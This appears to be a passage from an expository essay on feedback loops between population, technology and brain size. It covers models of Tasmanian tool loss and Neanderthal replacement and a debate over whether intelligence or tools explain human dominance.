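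Henrich built the model to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea cut them off. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about two dozen kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had once made bone tools too. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared soon afterwards.

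About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans came. Henrich puts the pool of learners at 800 to 1,000, leaving out children and the old and assuming that men and women learned different skills. A skill with α/β = 8 would slowly improve in a pool of 4,000 learners but decay in a pool of 1,000. A simple skill with a ratio of 5 would improve in both, which fits the evidence that Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer during the same period. The model assumes that Tasmanians were as intelligent as anyone else. The climate doesn't seem to explain their small toolkit either. People in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, hunted similar animals with bows, nets and harpoons. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they had contact with the South American mainland.

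Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute most of this. They accept only the loss of bone points as established, and a person can make a bone point by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After Tasmanians stopped making them, they still wove baskets and built bark canoes, which are harder to make.

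They also object that the model assumes everyone copies the best person, when children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people learn only from a parent, or copy whatever most people do, population size has no consistent effect on skill. Henrich had found that learning partly from parents slows the change without moving the threshold, but that result still requires people to copy the best person some of the time.

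The wider evidence is mixed at best. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex culture. Two supported an effect of population size, one with 10 groups in Oceania and the other with 45 small food-producing societies. The other six did not, and five of those pointed to environmental risk instead. The result also depends on what counts as complex. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found a much smaller role for population when it defined complexity by how much the parts of a technique depend on one another. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with paper planes in which the smaller groups improved the most.

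Small, isolated groups can probably lose skills that few of their members have mastered, as the Polar Inuit lost their kayaks, but this doesn't mean that a larger population always has better tools. Henrich's equation also leaves out the effect of skill on the number of learners, N. If better nets catch more fish and feed more children, N grows, which in turn raises skill.

### More people, more inventions

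In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assumes that better technology feeds more people, who in turn produce more inventions. An invention takes the same work to make whether ten people or ten million use it, so if everyone has the same small chance of a good idea, a larger population improves its technology faster.

Let T now be the level of technology and P the population. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. With a plausible value for the importance of land, output is T P^(2/3), and output per person is T / P^(1/3). Whenever people have more than they need to live, they raise more children, until output per person has fallen back to subsistence. Population therefore settles in proportion to T³, and technology that is twice as productive eventually supports eight times as many people. If technology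 improves at the percentage rate gP, where g is each person's inventiveness, then

(1/P) dP/dt = 3gP

A population four times as large grows four times as fast in percentage terms. In the growth equation, φ is 2 for population and 4 for technology. The feedback would be strong even if old inventions didn't help inventors. If each person added a fixed amount to technology, φ for technology would still be 3, because every improvement would lead to more inventors.

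Kremer compared this with estimates of world population. Each growth rate below is an average for the period that follows the date, and each doubling time is how long the population would take to double at that rate.

| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 230,000 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,000 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 1,200 |
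| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 120 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 |

The early figures are very rough, but population growth must have been tiny for the population to be so small after so long. This may explain why people accumulated knowledge for hundreds of thousands of years while controlling so little land. With only a few million people, there were few inventors. Farming and industry may also have needed another cause. When Kremer left out the most recent decades, one statistical test showed a break in the pattern around 1800.

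In 1960 a paper titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" extrapolated this pattern. As Bellina and colleagues recount, it fitted world population since the year 1 with a curve, roughly 215 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026. The curve gives 1.7 billion people for 1900, which is close to the true figure, and infinitely many for 2026. The actual population is about eight billion. This feedback stopped because people with higher incomes chose to have fewer children, so better technology no longer produced proportionally more people.

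A good fit doesn't prove that Kremer has the right mechanism. A very simple model in Korotayev and Malkov's *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) accounts for more than 99% of the variation in world population and output between the years 1 and 1973. But Bellina and colleagues derive the same population curve without including technology, by assuming that births depend on the number of possible pairs of people.

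Kremer's comparison of isolated regions is better evidence. When the ice melted, the sea separated five populations that had roughly similar levels of technology. By 1500, their technology ranked in order of land area. The Old World came first, then the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania. Flinders Island, at about 680 square kilometres, came last. Its inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea rose. The probability of this order arising by chance is 1 in 120.

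However, five cases are too few to separate the effect of population from everything else that comes with a larger area, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also fits the order of the five cases better than the sizes of the differences between them. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, but the estimate he used was 0.36.

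### Tools as parts of other tools

Tools also help to make tools by becoming parts of them, as when someone joins a shaft, a stone point and a binding to make a spear. The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things that are one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a simple rule for how it grows. If M is the number of kinds of objects, then

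next M = M(1 − μ) + s₂ × (possible pairs) + s₃ × (possible triples) + …

where μ is the share of existing objects that drop out of use at each step, and each s is the share of combinations that people turn into something new. If every combination works and nothing drops out, two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, and the next step gives more than 10³⁸. Two objects form only one pair, but three form three pairs and one triple, and the possibilities multiply from there.

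With more realistic values, growth is very slow for a long time before it explodes. If one combination in a hundred works, a stock of two objects takes 85 steps to pass ten billion. If one in ten thousand works, it takes 7,800 steps, though starting with ten objects instead of two reduces this to 20.

The sudden rise requires no new ability or outside event, because the same rule produces both the flat period and the explosion. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) applies the idea to the whole history of technology, starting from perhaps a dozen simple stone tools in the time of *Australopithecus*. The long flat period resembles prehistory. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes technological progress as extremely slow for almost all of modern humans' existence, which it puts at 200,000 years.

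Small differences in the rate at which objects are lost can determine whether the explosion happens. With two objects and a success rate of one in a hundred, the stock shrinks to nothing if more than 0.5% of objects disappear at each step. If 0.499% disappear, the explosion still happens, after about 500 steps.

Nobody can measure what share of all possible combinations would work, so one can choose a share that puts the explosion at almost any date. The rule also assumes that people try more combinations as soon as more exist. Cortês and colleagues acknowledge that the number of inventors may limit how many ideas people can produce and test. Patent data suggest that it does. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of US patents grew very rapidly until about 1860 but only exponentially after that, which corresponds to a φ of about 1.

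### Culture and larger brains

A slower feedback loop works through genetic evolution. Knowledge helps people survive, so those whose brains can learn and store more of it leave more offspring. A population with larger brains can hold more knowledge, which makes even larger brains a net advantage. Washburn made a similar argument about stone tools, but this one covers all learned knowledge, including which plants are safe to eat.

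*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) simulated the loop with 50 groups that each began with ten individuals. In the simulation, a larger brain lowers an individual's chance of survival, but it can hold more knowledge, which raises that chance. Individuals learn through experience or from a parent, and may later learn from knowledgeable members of the older generation. Brain size and the tendency to learn from others both evolve. The paper counts a population as having cumulative culture if an average individual would have less than a one in a thousand chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone.

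Few simulated species reached that point, and those that did needed several conditions at once. Copying had to be nearly perfect if everyone began by learning alone, though about 85% accuracy could be enough if learning from others was already common. The ancestors had to be good enough at solving problems alone to have knowledge worth copying, but not so good that copying gave them no advantage. Knowledge also had to bring enough food or safety to make up for the demands of a larger brain. Populations in which a few individuals had most of the offspring tended to evolve into large-brained animals that learned alone, and often died out.

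Such narrow conditions could explain why only one living lineage took this path, though a simulation can only show that the loop is possible. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) also reports a runaway in a separate simulation, so the result doesn't depend on one program.

*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* contrasts the cultural explanation with a rival one that has its own feedback loop. If individuals compete by outwitting one another, each improvement in cunning favours more cunning in everyone else, and brains grow even if no useful techniques accumulate. Both loops may have operated. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that social competition could have made our ancestors better at reading other minds, which later helped them to copy accurately.

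Neither loop can explain the past ten thousand years. Large heads make birth difficult, and genetic change takes many generations. Muthukrishna and colleagues argue that once brains had reached their size limit, knowledge could still grow because people divided it among specialists and spent more of their youth learning.

### What slows the growth

Inventors usually find the easy ideas first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimate that research productivity across the US economy halves every 13 years, a figure Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*. Research effort must therefore double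 every 13 years to keep growth constant.

A version of the growth equation that Kremer takes from the economist Charles Jones shows how growth can continue anyway:

dT/dt = g P T^φ

Here P is the number of people doing research, and φ measures only the help that existing technology gives them. If φ is 0.5 and P stays constant, the percentage growth of technology falls towards zero. If P instead grows by 2% a year, the growth rate settles at 2% / (1 − 0.5), or 4% a year. Weak feedback can therefore be hard to notice when progress is steady, because a growing number of researchers makes up for it.

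This also reconciles Bloom and colleagues with Kremer. Ideas could have been getting harder to find throughout history while growth still accelerated, as long as better technology kept increasing the population. Now that families are smaller, research effort has to grow mainly through a larger share of people doing research, and that share can't exceed 100%. Forecasts of runaway progress in AI research depend on machines making up for the shortage of human researchers.

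Whether ideas are getting "harder to find" depends on how we measure research productivity. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why a constant number of researchers should be expected to produce constant percentage growth. If they added the same absolute amount every year, percentage growth per researcher would fall even though no idea had become harder to find. This is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but it doesn't change the number of researchers that exponential growth requires.

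Tools also cost energy, materials and labour to maintain. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, built this into a simulation that represents a society's needs and goals as one string of ones and zeros and its technology as another. If S is the length of the string of needs, T the length of the technology string, and E how closely the two match on a scale from 0 to 1, the society's resources are

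S × E − T × (1 − E)

The first term is what useful technology provides, and the second is what the society uses up by keeping technology that doesn't meet a need. With both strings 20 digits long and a match of 0.8, the society has 16 − 4 = 12 units to use for changing its technology or its goals. At a match of 0.5 it has none, and development stops.

Most simulated societies ended this way. Open-ended growth was extremely rare and occurred only when technology and goals adapted to each other while random changes kept opening up new goals. The formula makes failure rather easy, since each digit of unsuitable technology takes away as much as a digit of suitable technology adds. Still, the simulation shows why a society can stop developing even when many inventions remain possible. Trying to invent requires a surplus, and poorly chosen tools reduce that surplus.

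### Head starts and copying

Whether a runaway process favours whoever starts first depends on φ. Suppose two populations follow the original growth equation with c = 0.1, and one starts with 10% more tools. At t = 18, its lead has shrunk to about 5% if φ is 0.5 and is still 10% if φ is 1. If φ is 1.5, the leader has 3.5 times as many tools as the follower. A small head start therefore becomes decisive only if feedback is strong and the follower has to invent everything for itself.

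Followers can often copy technology instead of inventing it. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire and had not invented much of the technology it used, but was rich because it had the skills and institutions to use other countries' inventions. Copying also lets a follower skip the leader's failed attempts.

As a rough model, suppose that the leader's technology grows at a rate r, while the follower only copies, closing the gap at a rate k. The follower then settles at a fraction k / (k + r) of the leader's level, so the relative gap depends on how fast the leader grows compared with how fast the follower copies. If k is 10% a year and the leader grows by 2% a year, the follower stays at about 83% of the leader's level. If the leader's growth rises to 50% a year, the follower falls back to about 17%.

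Distance, secrecy, a lack of materials and skills that take years to learn all slow copying. The sea cut Britain off from the rest of Europe around 5500 BC, and farming did not arrive until about 4000 BC, when immigrants brought it. A group with a temporary lead can also take its rivals' land or kill them before they copy its tools, so a head start can become permanent even without explosive growth.

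Other animals are at the greatest disadvantage because they can't copy human technology. A lion that learns to avoid people with spears still can't make one. Humans therefore didn't need strong feedback to dominate lions eventually. Even with φ = 0.5, human weapons would have kept improving while the lion's teeth and claws stayed much the same. Strong feedback matters more for explaining why human control grew so quickly in the past few thousand years, and for contests with other humans, who could copy a rival's better spear.

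## Neanderthals and modern humans

Neanderthals were close relatives of modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) who lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. They had large brains and made good tools, so they could in principle have copied better spears from modern humans. They still disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. No other contest between two toolmaking species has left so much evidence, but researchers disagree about whether modern humans had any advantage.

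### Brains, tools and numbers

| | Neanderthals | Modern humans |
|---|---|---|
| Time in Europe | at least 430,000 to about 40,000 years ago | from about 47,000 years ago |
| Average brain volume | roughly 1,400 to 1,500 ml | 1,330 ml today |
| Stone tools around the time of contact | Mousterian, mostly flakes from prepared stones | Proto-Aurignacian, with many small, narrow blades |
| Population | 5,000 to 70,000 | tens of thousands to millions across Eurasia |

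The dates come from Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*. Researchers disagree most about when Neanderthals disappeared from Spain and Portugal. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* suggests that they survived in southern Iberia until about 36,000 years ago, and others have proposed 30,000. Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, cite newer work that attributes the latest dates to contamination with modern carbon and finds that the youngest sites are 41,000 to 42,000 years old. Estimates of how long the two species overlapped range from about 2,600 to 15,000 years.

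Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, but they also had heavier bodies, so the two species' brains were similar in size relative to their bodies. Brain size therefore gives no reason to think modern humans were more intelligent.

Archaeologists are also unsure who made some of the tools. Two toolkits from the time of contact, the Châtelperronian in France and the Uluzzian in Italy, include features once thought typical of modern humans. Many archaeologists attribute at least the Châtelperronian to Neanderthals. But at Arcy-sur-Cure in France, archaeologists found a Neanderthal bone and one attributed to a modern human in the same layer.

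The population figures are the least certain. Geneticists estimate an "effective" population, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate as the real one. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) cites an effective population of 3,000 to 3,900 Neanderthals, though the actual population was probably larger. Most evidence suggests modern humans were more numerous, but it doesn't explain why.

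### A cultural lead that grows

*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) builds the feedback between population size and culture into the standard equations for competing species. Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, restate it in terms of skilled individuals. If N is the density of Neanderthals and H that of modern humans, Neanderthal numbers change at the rate

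dN/dt = r N (1 − (N + bH) / M)

Here r is the growth rate when land is plentiful, and M is the density the land can support. The number b measures how much the two species' resource needs overlap. If b is 0.5, two modern humans take as much from Neanderthals as one extra Neanderthal would. The equation for modern humans has the same form.

The number of people an area can support, M, depends on how many of them are skilled. In one of Wakano and colleagues' examples, an area supports 50 people if at least 11 of them are skilled, but only 20 otherwise. Half of any population learns and keeps the skill. A population of 20 therefore has 10 skilled members and stays at 20, while a population of 50 has 25 and stays at 50. Two equally intelligent populations can remain at these different sizes indefinitely.

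Suppose the larger population is modern human and the smaller one is Neanderthal. With b = 0.5, the 50 modern humans put as much pressure on the land as 25 Neanderthals would. The land can support only 20 Neanderthals, so they die out. With b = 0.1, the modern humans put only as much pressure on the land as 5 Neanderthals would, and about 15 Neanderthals survive. Wakano and colleagues call this second outcome assimilation, because interbreeding would probably absorb the survivors.

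Gilpin and colleagues found that a small group of modern humans with a higher level of culture could displace a larger Neanderthal population. This works best if the newcomers multiply faster than their skills fade. When the model includes migration across a continent, a thin wave of modern humans usually arrives first and lives alongside Neanderthals. A denser wave with more skilled people then replaces the Neanderthals.

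The model doesn't explain why modern humans had the cultural lead. Wakano and colleagues assume that historical chance put them in the high state and Neanderthals in the low one, and admit that this "may be special pleading". A small difference in learning could have had the same effect. If 60% of modern humans, rather than half, kept the skill, a population of 20 would have 12 skilled members and would grow to 50 without luck. Archaeologists would then see better tools and denser settlements, and could easily overlook the slight difference in learning that caused them.

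### Migration and chance

In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) show that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without any advantage over them. In their model, modern humans start in Africa, and Neanderthals start in Europe and the Levant (the lands along the eastern Mediterranean). At each step, a random band dies out, and a copy of another band from the same region, chosen at random regardless of species, replaces it. Occasionally, a band from Africa tries to settle in Europe.

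In Kolodny and Feldman's model, Neanderthals are certain to disappear eventually if migration goes only from Africa to Europe. Modern humans who die out in Europe can be replaced by migrants from Africa, but Neanderthals have no population elsewhere to replace them. When the model allows migration in both directions, modern humans still usually win because their home population is larger.

They also checked whether this could happen quickly enough. With 5,000 people in Europe, living in bands of 50, the model was compatible with a 12,000-year overlap as long as each territory changed hands at least about once every 500 years.

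Shultz and colleagues think chance is too slow and too unreliable. They put 50 Neanderthal bands and 50 modern human bands in a line. When a band at the border dies, a modern human band replaces it with probability f, and a Neanderthal band does so otherwise. The chance that modern humans eventually take the whole line is

1 / (1 + ((1 − f) / f)⁵⁰)

The probability that modern humans replace Neanderthals is 50% if neither species has an advantage (f = 0.5), but 88% if f is 0.51 and 98% if f is 0.52. An advantage too small to show up in the archaeological record could therefore have decided the outcome. Replacement by chance alone took about five times as long as replacement with f = 0.55. If bands last 20 years, replacement by chance would take at least 50,000 years, far longer than the two species overlapped.

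The line probably exaggerates how slow chance would be, because only bands at the border can change species, whereas in Kolodny and Feldman's main model a band can replace any other in its region. Shultz and colleagues' stronger objection is that one-way migration may itself reflect an advantage, since something must explain why modern humans could settle in Neanderthal territory but not the reverse. They apply the same objection to a larger starting population, but Africa could have supported more people simply because it had more habitable land.

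Modern humans also replaced other archaic groups in Africa, as well as the Denisovans, relatives of the Neanderthals who lived in Asia. Shultz and colleagues calculate that if each of the three contests had been a coin flip, modern humans would have won all three only one time in eight. But the three outcomes weren't independent if the same large African population supplied the migrants each time.

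### Too few to survive

Vaesen and colleagues left modern humans out of their model altogether. They simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 for up to 10,000 years, using birth and death rates based mainly on living hunter-gatherers. They then added inbreeding, random variation in births and deaths, and Allee effects, which are the difficulties that members of a sparse population have in finding mates and helpers. With Allee effects, the share of women who give birth in a given year is

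0.33 × N / (N + A)

where N is the population size and A is the strength of the effect. Without it, women have a child about every three years. For a population that starts at 1,000, setting A to 301 lengthens the interval to about four years, and all ten simulated populations died out. Living hunter-gatherers average between 2.3 and 5.4 years, so an interval of four years would not be unusual.

That shows how little could have pushed Neanderthals into decline, though not that they had such long intervals. Similarly, in the model in *Living on the edge*, a fall of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest children wipes out the Neanderthals in under 2,000 years. Even a slight disadvantage in getting food could have been enough.

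Inbreeding mattered much less in Vaesen and colleagues' simulations. With the levels of harmful genes estimated for living people, it endangered only populations that started with 50 individuals. Recent DNA evidence also counts against inbreeding as a cause of the extinction. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues analysed DNA from 27 late Neanderthals from Belgium and France. The one whose genome they read in most detail had none of the long, identical stretches of DNA that recent inbreeding leaves. Harmful mutations were also no more common than in earlier Neanderthals. Co-author Benjamin Peter told BBC Science Focus that "this population in Belgium and France does not seem to be dying out" (Day, *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, 2026).

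According to *Europe’s Late Neanderthals descended from a single population* (University of Tübingen, March 2026), a major population turnover left the last European Neanderthals with little genetic diversity. This is compatible with what Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found, because a population can have low diversity for a long time without close relatives having children together. They also found much less diversity in Neanderthals than in living people. Their evidence comes mostly from one region, though, and Neanderthals elsewhere may have been more isolated.

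It is harder for Vaesen and colleagues to explain why Neanderthals died out when they did, after living in small populations for hundreds of thousands of years. They argue that a small population will eventually have a long run of bad luck, and that modern humans may have made this more likely by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them. On this account, modern humans contributed to the extinction without being better at anything.

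### Climate and competition

*Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020) compares several possible causes in one simulation. Neanderthals and modern humans move through a changing ice-age landscape, compete for the same food and sometimes interbreed. Timmermann switched abrupt climate change, interbreeding and competition on or off and compared the results with archaeological and genetic data.

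Rapid climate swings mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not cause the extinction of the whole species. Timmermann's simulation produced a realistic extinction only when he made modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food. He entered this advantage as a number, so the simulation can't show where it came from. He suggested better hunting, stronger immune systems or higher birth rates, according to Archaeology Magazine's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* (2020).

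Other work also suggests that climate was unlikely to be the main cause. Wakano and colleagues note that Neanderthal populations had repeatedly recovered when conditions improved. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* found that the area suitable for Neanderthals was stable or growing while their numbers fell. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction*, published in November 2026, covers a newer set of simulations in which climate rarely drove Neanderthals extinct unless the incoming modern human populations grew large.

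### The genes that survived

Neanderthals and modern humans had children together, and Neanderthal DNA makes up about 1 to 4% of the DNA of living people outside Africa. Even at 1%, the more than six billion people outside Africa together carry as much Neanderthal DNA as 60 million Neanderthals would have. When the species was alive, its population was an estimated 70,000 at most.

The Neanderthals lost their land and disappeared as a separate population, but some of their genes now exist in far more copies than before the extinction. A species can therefore lose a contest while some of its genes win, in the sense of leaving more copies. Only part of the Neanderthal genome survives in people today, and different people carry different pieces of it.

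Interbreeding might have caused the Neanderthals' disappearance. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* assumes that small groups of modern humans repeatedly joined Neanderthal communities. If each round of immigration supplies a share m of the community's ancestry, the Neanderthal share after n rounds is (1 − m)ⁿ. With m = 5%, about 2% of the community's ancestry is Neanderthal after 76 rounds.

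If interbreeding had gradually diluted Neanderthal groups, many late Neanderthals should have had recent modern human ancestors. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report that none of the 16 Neanderthals from the past 50,000 years with suitable DNA shows any sign of such ancestry. But all 13 modern humans from Eurasia whose genomes are more than 40,000 years old had Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. Perhaps the children of mixed couples mostly grew up in modern human groups, or the mixing happened where few Neanderthal remains have preserved DNA. Still, the evidence so far fits the absorption of a few Neanderthals into modern human groups better than the gradual dilution of Neanderthal groups.

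### Genes that affect the brain

Archaeologists disagree about whether modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals. Many think modern humans had better technology and perhaps better minds. Others see no substantial difference and point to Neanderthals' varied diets, complex tools and signs of symbolic behaviour.

Geneticists can look for differences that stone tools don't show. *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?* counts slightly fewer than 100 changes to proteins that nearly all living people share but Neanderthals lacked. The best known is in the gene TKTL1. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues tested both versions of the gene in animal brains and in organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human cells. The modern version produced more of the stem cells that make neurons in the outer part of the brain. The team suggested that this change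 had helped to enlarge the frontal lobe, which is important for planning.

Critics pointed out that some living people carry the Neanderthal version of TKTL1. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* (Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues, 2025) found 62 carriers among about 450,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a health database. Brain scans were available for only five unrelated carriers, and their frontal lobes looked ordinary. TKTL1 is on the X chromosome, so men have just one copy and male carriers lack the modern version. Four of the nine male carriers in the education comparison had a college or university degree.

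These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect, and volunteers for a health study may be better educated than average. But if the modern version were essential to human reasoning, carriers of the old version should differ much more. A change in one gene could also have mattered only in combination with changes in other genes.

Another candidate is an enzyme that became less active in modern humans after they split from Neanderthals, as Ju, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *The activity and expression of adenylosuccinate lyase were reduced*. Female mice given one of the genetic changes responsible got to water more readily than their littermates. This is evidence that the change affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that modern humans were better at learning or solving problems. Molz and colleagues also found living people who carry the older version at 17 of 37 other places in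 the genome where researchers had thought everyone carried the modern one.

### What each explanation predicts

Kolodny and Feldman note that modern humans were in the Levant by 120,000 years ago and may have overlapped with Neanderthals there for tens of thousands of years. Neanderthals survived these early encounters. If individual intelligence was decisive, modern humans should have had an advantage then too. Their minds may have changed before their later expansion, but neither brain size nor the known genetic differences show that they did. The early groups may also have been too small for greater intelligence to matter.

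The ability to make tools can't explain why modern humans replaced Neanderthals, because both species had it. The explanation could instead be that modern humans had better tools at the time. Small blades are a plausible example, since people could fit them into weapons and replace them when they broke, but archaeologists dispute how useful they were. If better tools explain the replacement, Neanderthals who adopted similar ones should have survived longer. Researchers could test this with the Châtelperronian tool industry if they settle who made it and date its sites more precisely.

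If the feedback explanation is right, a small lead in skill or numbers would grow, so early encounters could go either way but later ones would be one-sided. The long delay before the replacement and the larger modern human population both fit this explanation. But they also fit Kolodny and Feldman's model, in which repeated migration from a larger population is enough to cause the replacement, without any difference in skill.

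The two models predict different histories. If chance alone decided the outcome, Neanderthals should often have retaken territory, and better tools need not have spread as modern human numbers grew. In Gilpin and colleagues' feedback model, skills and population density rose together, with a thin first wave followed by a dense one. Archaeologists would have to track both tools and numbers within single regions over a few centuries to tell these histories apart. But radiocarbon dates near 40,000 years can be off by more than a few centuries, and estimates of the Neanderthal population differ by a factor of 14.

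## Whether credit can be divided between intelligence and tools

Better evidence might show whether modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals, had better weapons or were only more numerous. But if all three contributed, it would not necessarily show how much credit each deserves. The exchange between Gloor and Baumann that began with the remark about lions is largely about this problem. Magnus Vinding, who also took part, thought the word "intelligence" had confused the whole discussion.

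### Gloor, Baumann and Vinding

Gloor holds that tools amplify differences in intelligence. A lion would eat Albert Einstein, but not necessarily a local hunter who knows how to keep lions away. In a simple environment with few tools to find, general intelligence makes little practical difference. Gloor thinks that even a superintelligence would most likely have achieved nothing special in the Stone Age, because it might have run out of electricity first. In a world full of useful objects, the same intelligence achieves much more. Gloor also thinks that benefiting from culture requires a threshold level of intelligence, which humans reach but lions and chimpanzees do not.

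Gloor points to an environment that rewards intelligence, but Baumann argues that billions of people, living and dead, have made each human more powerful by building tools and passing on knowledge. On this view, the lion "just got unlucky" because nobody did the same for lions. The apparent threshold between chimpanzees and humans may only reflect that people designed their tools for people.

Gloor asked whether lions could make human lives miserable in a world full of tools designed for lions. Baumann said yes, or at least that chimpanzees or elephants could, but only in the sense that such a world is physically possible. Nobody has a reason to build tools for lions. Gloor also asked what it would mean to design a tool for less intelligent users, since the point of intelligence is to make the most of useful things. Baumann called this a fair point but replied that some tools may demand less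 ability. An automatic door, for instance, works as well for a dog as for a person.

In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, Vinding suggests that lions with armour as a tool could have killed humans in large numbers. But armour that lions evolved would be a tool only in a very broad sense, and manufactured armour would need an intelligent maker.

Vinding rejects the contrast between intelligence and tools. A competent head on a body without arms or legs would lack the tools to escape a lion. Humans have an unusual set of tools, including upright walking, vocal cords, skilful hands and a brain that can acquire culture. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* describes modern engineering in the same way. New machines come from a large system of tools in which human ingenuity is one component, alongside software that does calculations no person could do.

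Gloor took Vinding to mean that inborn differences in intelligence don't matter much, and offered the mathematician John von Neumann as a counterexample. Von Neumann founded game theory as a mathematical discipline, among other major achievements, with a brain of ordinary size. Vinding denied holding this view and agreed that such differences clearly matter in many contexts. But he argued that abilities vary along many dimensions, and that a genius for mathematics would not have made von Neumann good at taking over the world. He noted that von Neumann reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union immediately. Vinding suggested looking at Vladimir Putin or Donald Trump for a brain suited to gaining power, if their brains were the main reason they gained it.

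Von Neumann's lead over other mathematicians of his time is good evidence that intelligence matters among people who have similar tools. They had much the same books, universities and colleagues, so his brain probably explains much of his lead. But his example tells us little about why humans dominate lions, because people without his gifts dominate them just as thoroughly.

### The wide sense of "tool"

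Vinding extends the word "tool" far beyond the human body. RNA built DNA, DNA built the structures of the brain, and Vinding counts all three as tools, so it is "tools all the way down". On this view, what people call intelligence is just the product of many tools, with no special ingredient.

If everything that helps an organism reach a goal is a tool, then it is trivially true that humans dominate because of tools. A lion's claws and eyes are tools too, and "humans have better tools" only means that humans have more of whatever helps. No fossil or experiment could count against that claim. Gloor's early definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals had the same defect, but gave all the credit to intelligence.

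Vinding thinks that none of these tools controls the others, and that influence runs in many directions between them. He compares intelligence to a country's gross domestic product (GDP), a single informative number that results from countless causes. People do not expect GDP to explode once it reaches a certain level, and Vinding sees no more reason to expect this of intelligence. He would be wrong about the direction of influence, and the brain would deserve a special place among the tools, if better reasoning reliably produced better materials, energy and machines while these did little to improve reasoning. Human evolution doesn't look so one-sided, since food preparation and accumulated knowledge may both have helped brains to grow.

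Vinding also argues that if all of humanity lost just one of its unusual tools, such as hands or vocal cords, people would be almost completely incapable. This is doubtful for vocal cords, because deaf communities have complete sign languages. Where the claim is true, it shows that the tool is necessary, but not how much the tool contributes. For example, a car needs both fuel and wheels, but we can't infer from this which does more to move it.

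The narrower definitions are more useful here because they separate things that can change independently, as when someone gives a herder a rifle.

### Bricks and mortar

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), Lewontin criticises attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. He argues that when causes interact to produce a single result, nobody can assign each of them a share. He gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who did more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Nor can anyone say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

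The same problem arises for intelligence and tools. As a simple model, let

power = ability × tools

where "tools" includes the knowledge that other people have supplied. Both start at 1. Ability then rises to 3 and tools to 1,000, so power rises from 1 to 3,000, a gain of 2,999. The numbers measure effects on power. An ability of 3 means that someone achieves three times as much with the same tools, not that their brain is three times as large. (Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's own examples don't keep effects and measurable factors clearly apart.)

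If ability rises first, power goes from 1 to 3, and better tools then raise it to 3,000. If tools improve first, power goes from 1 to 1,000, and greater ability then raises it to 3,000.

| Order of the changes | Gain from ability | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ability rises first | 2 | 2,997 |
| Tools rise first | 2,000 | 999 |

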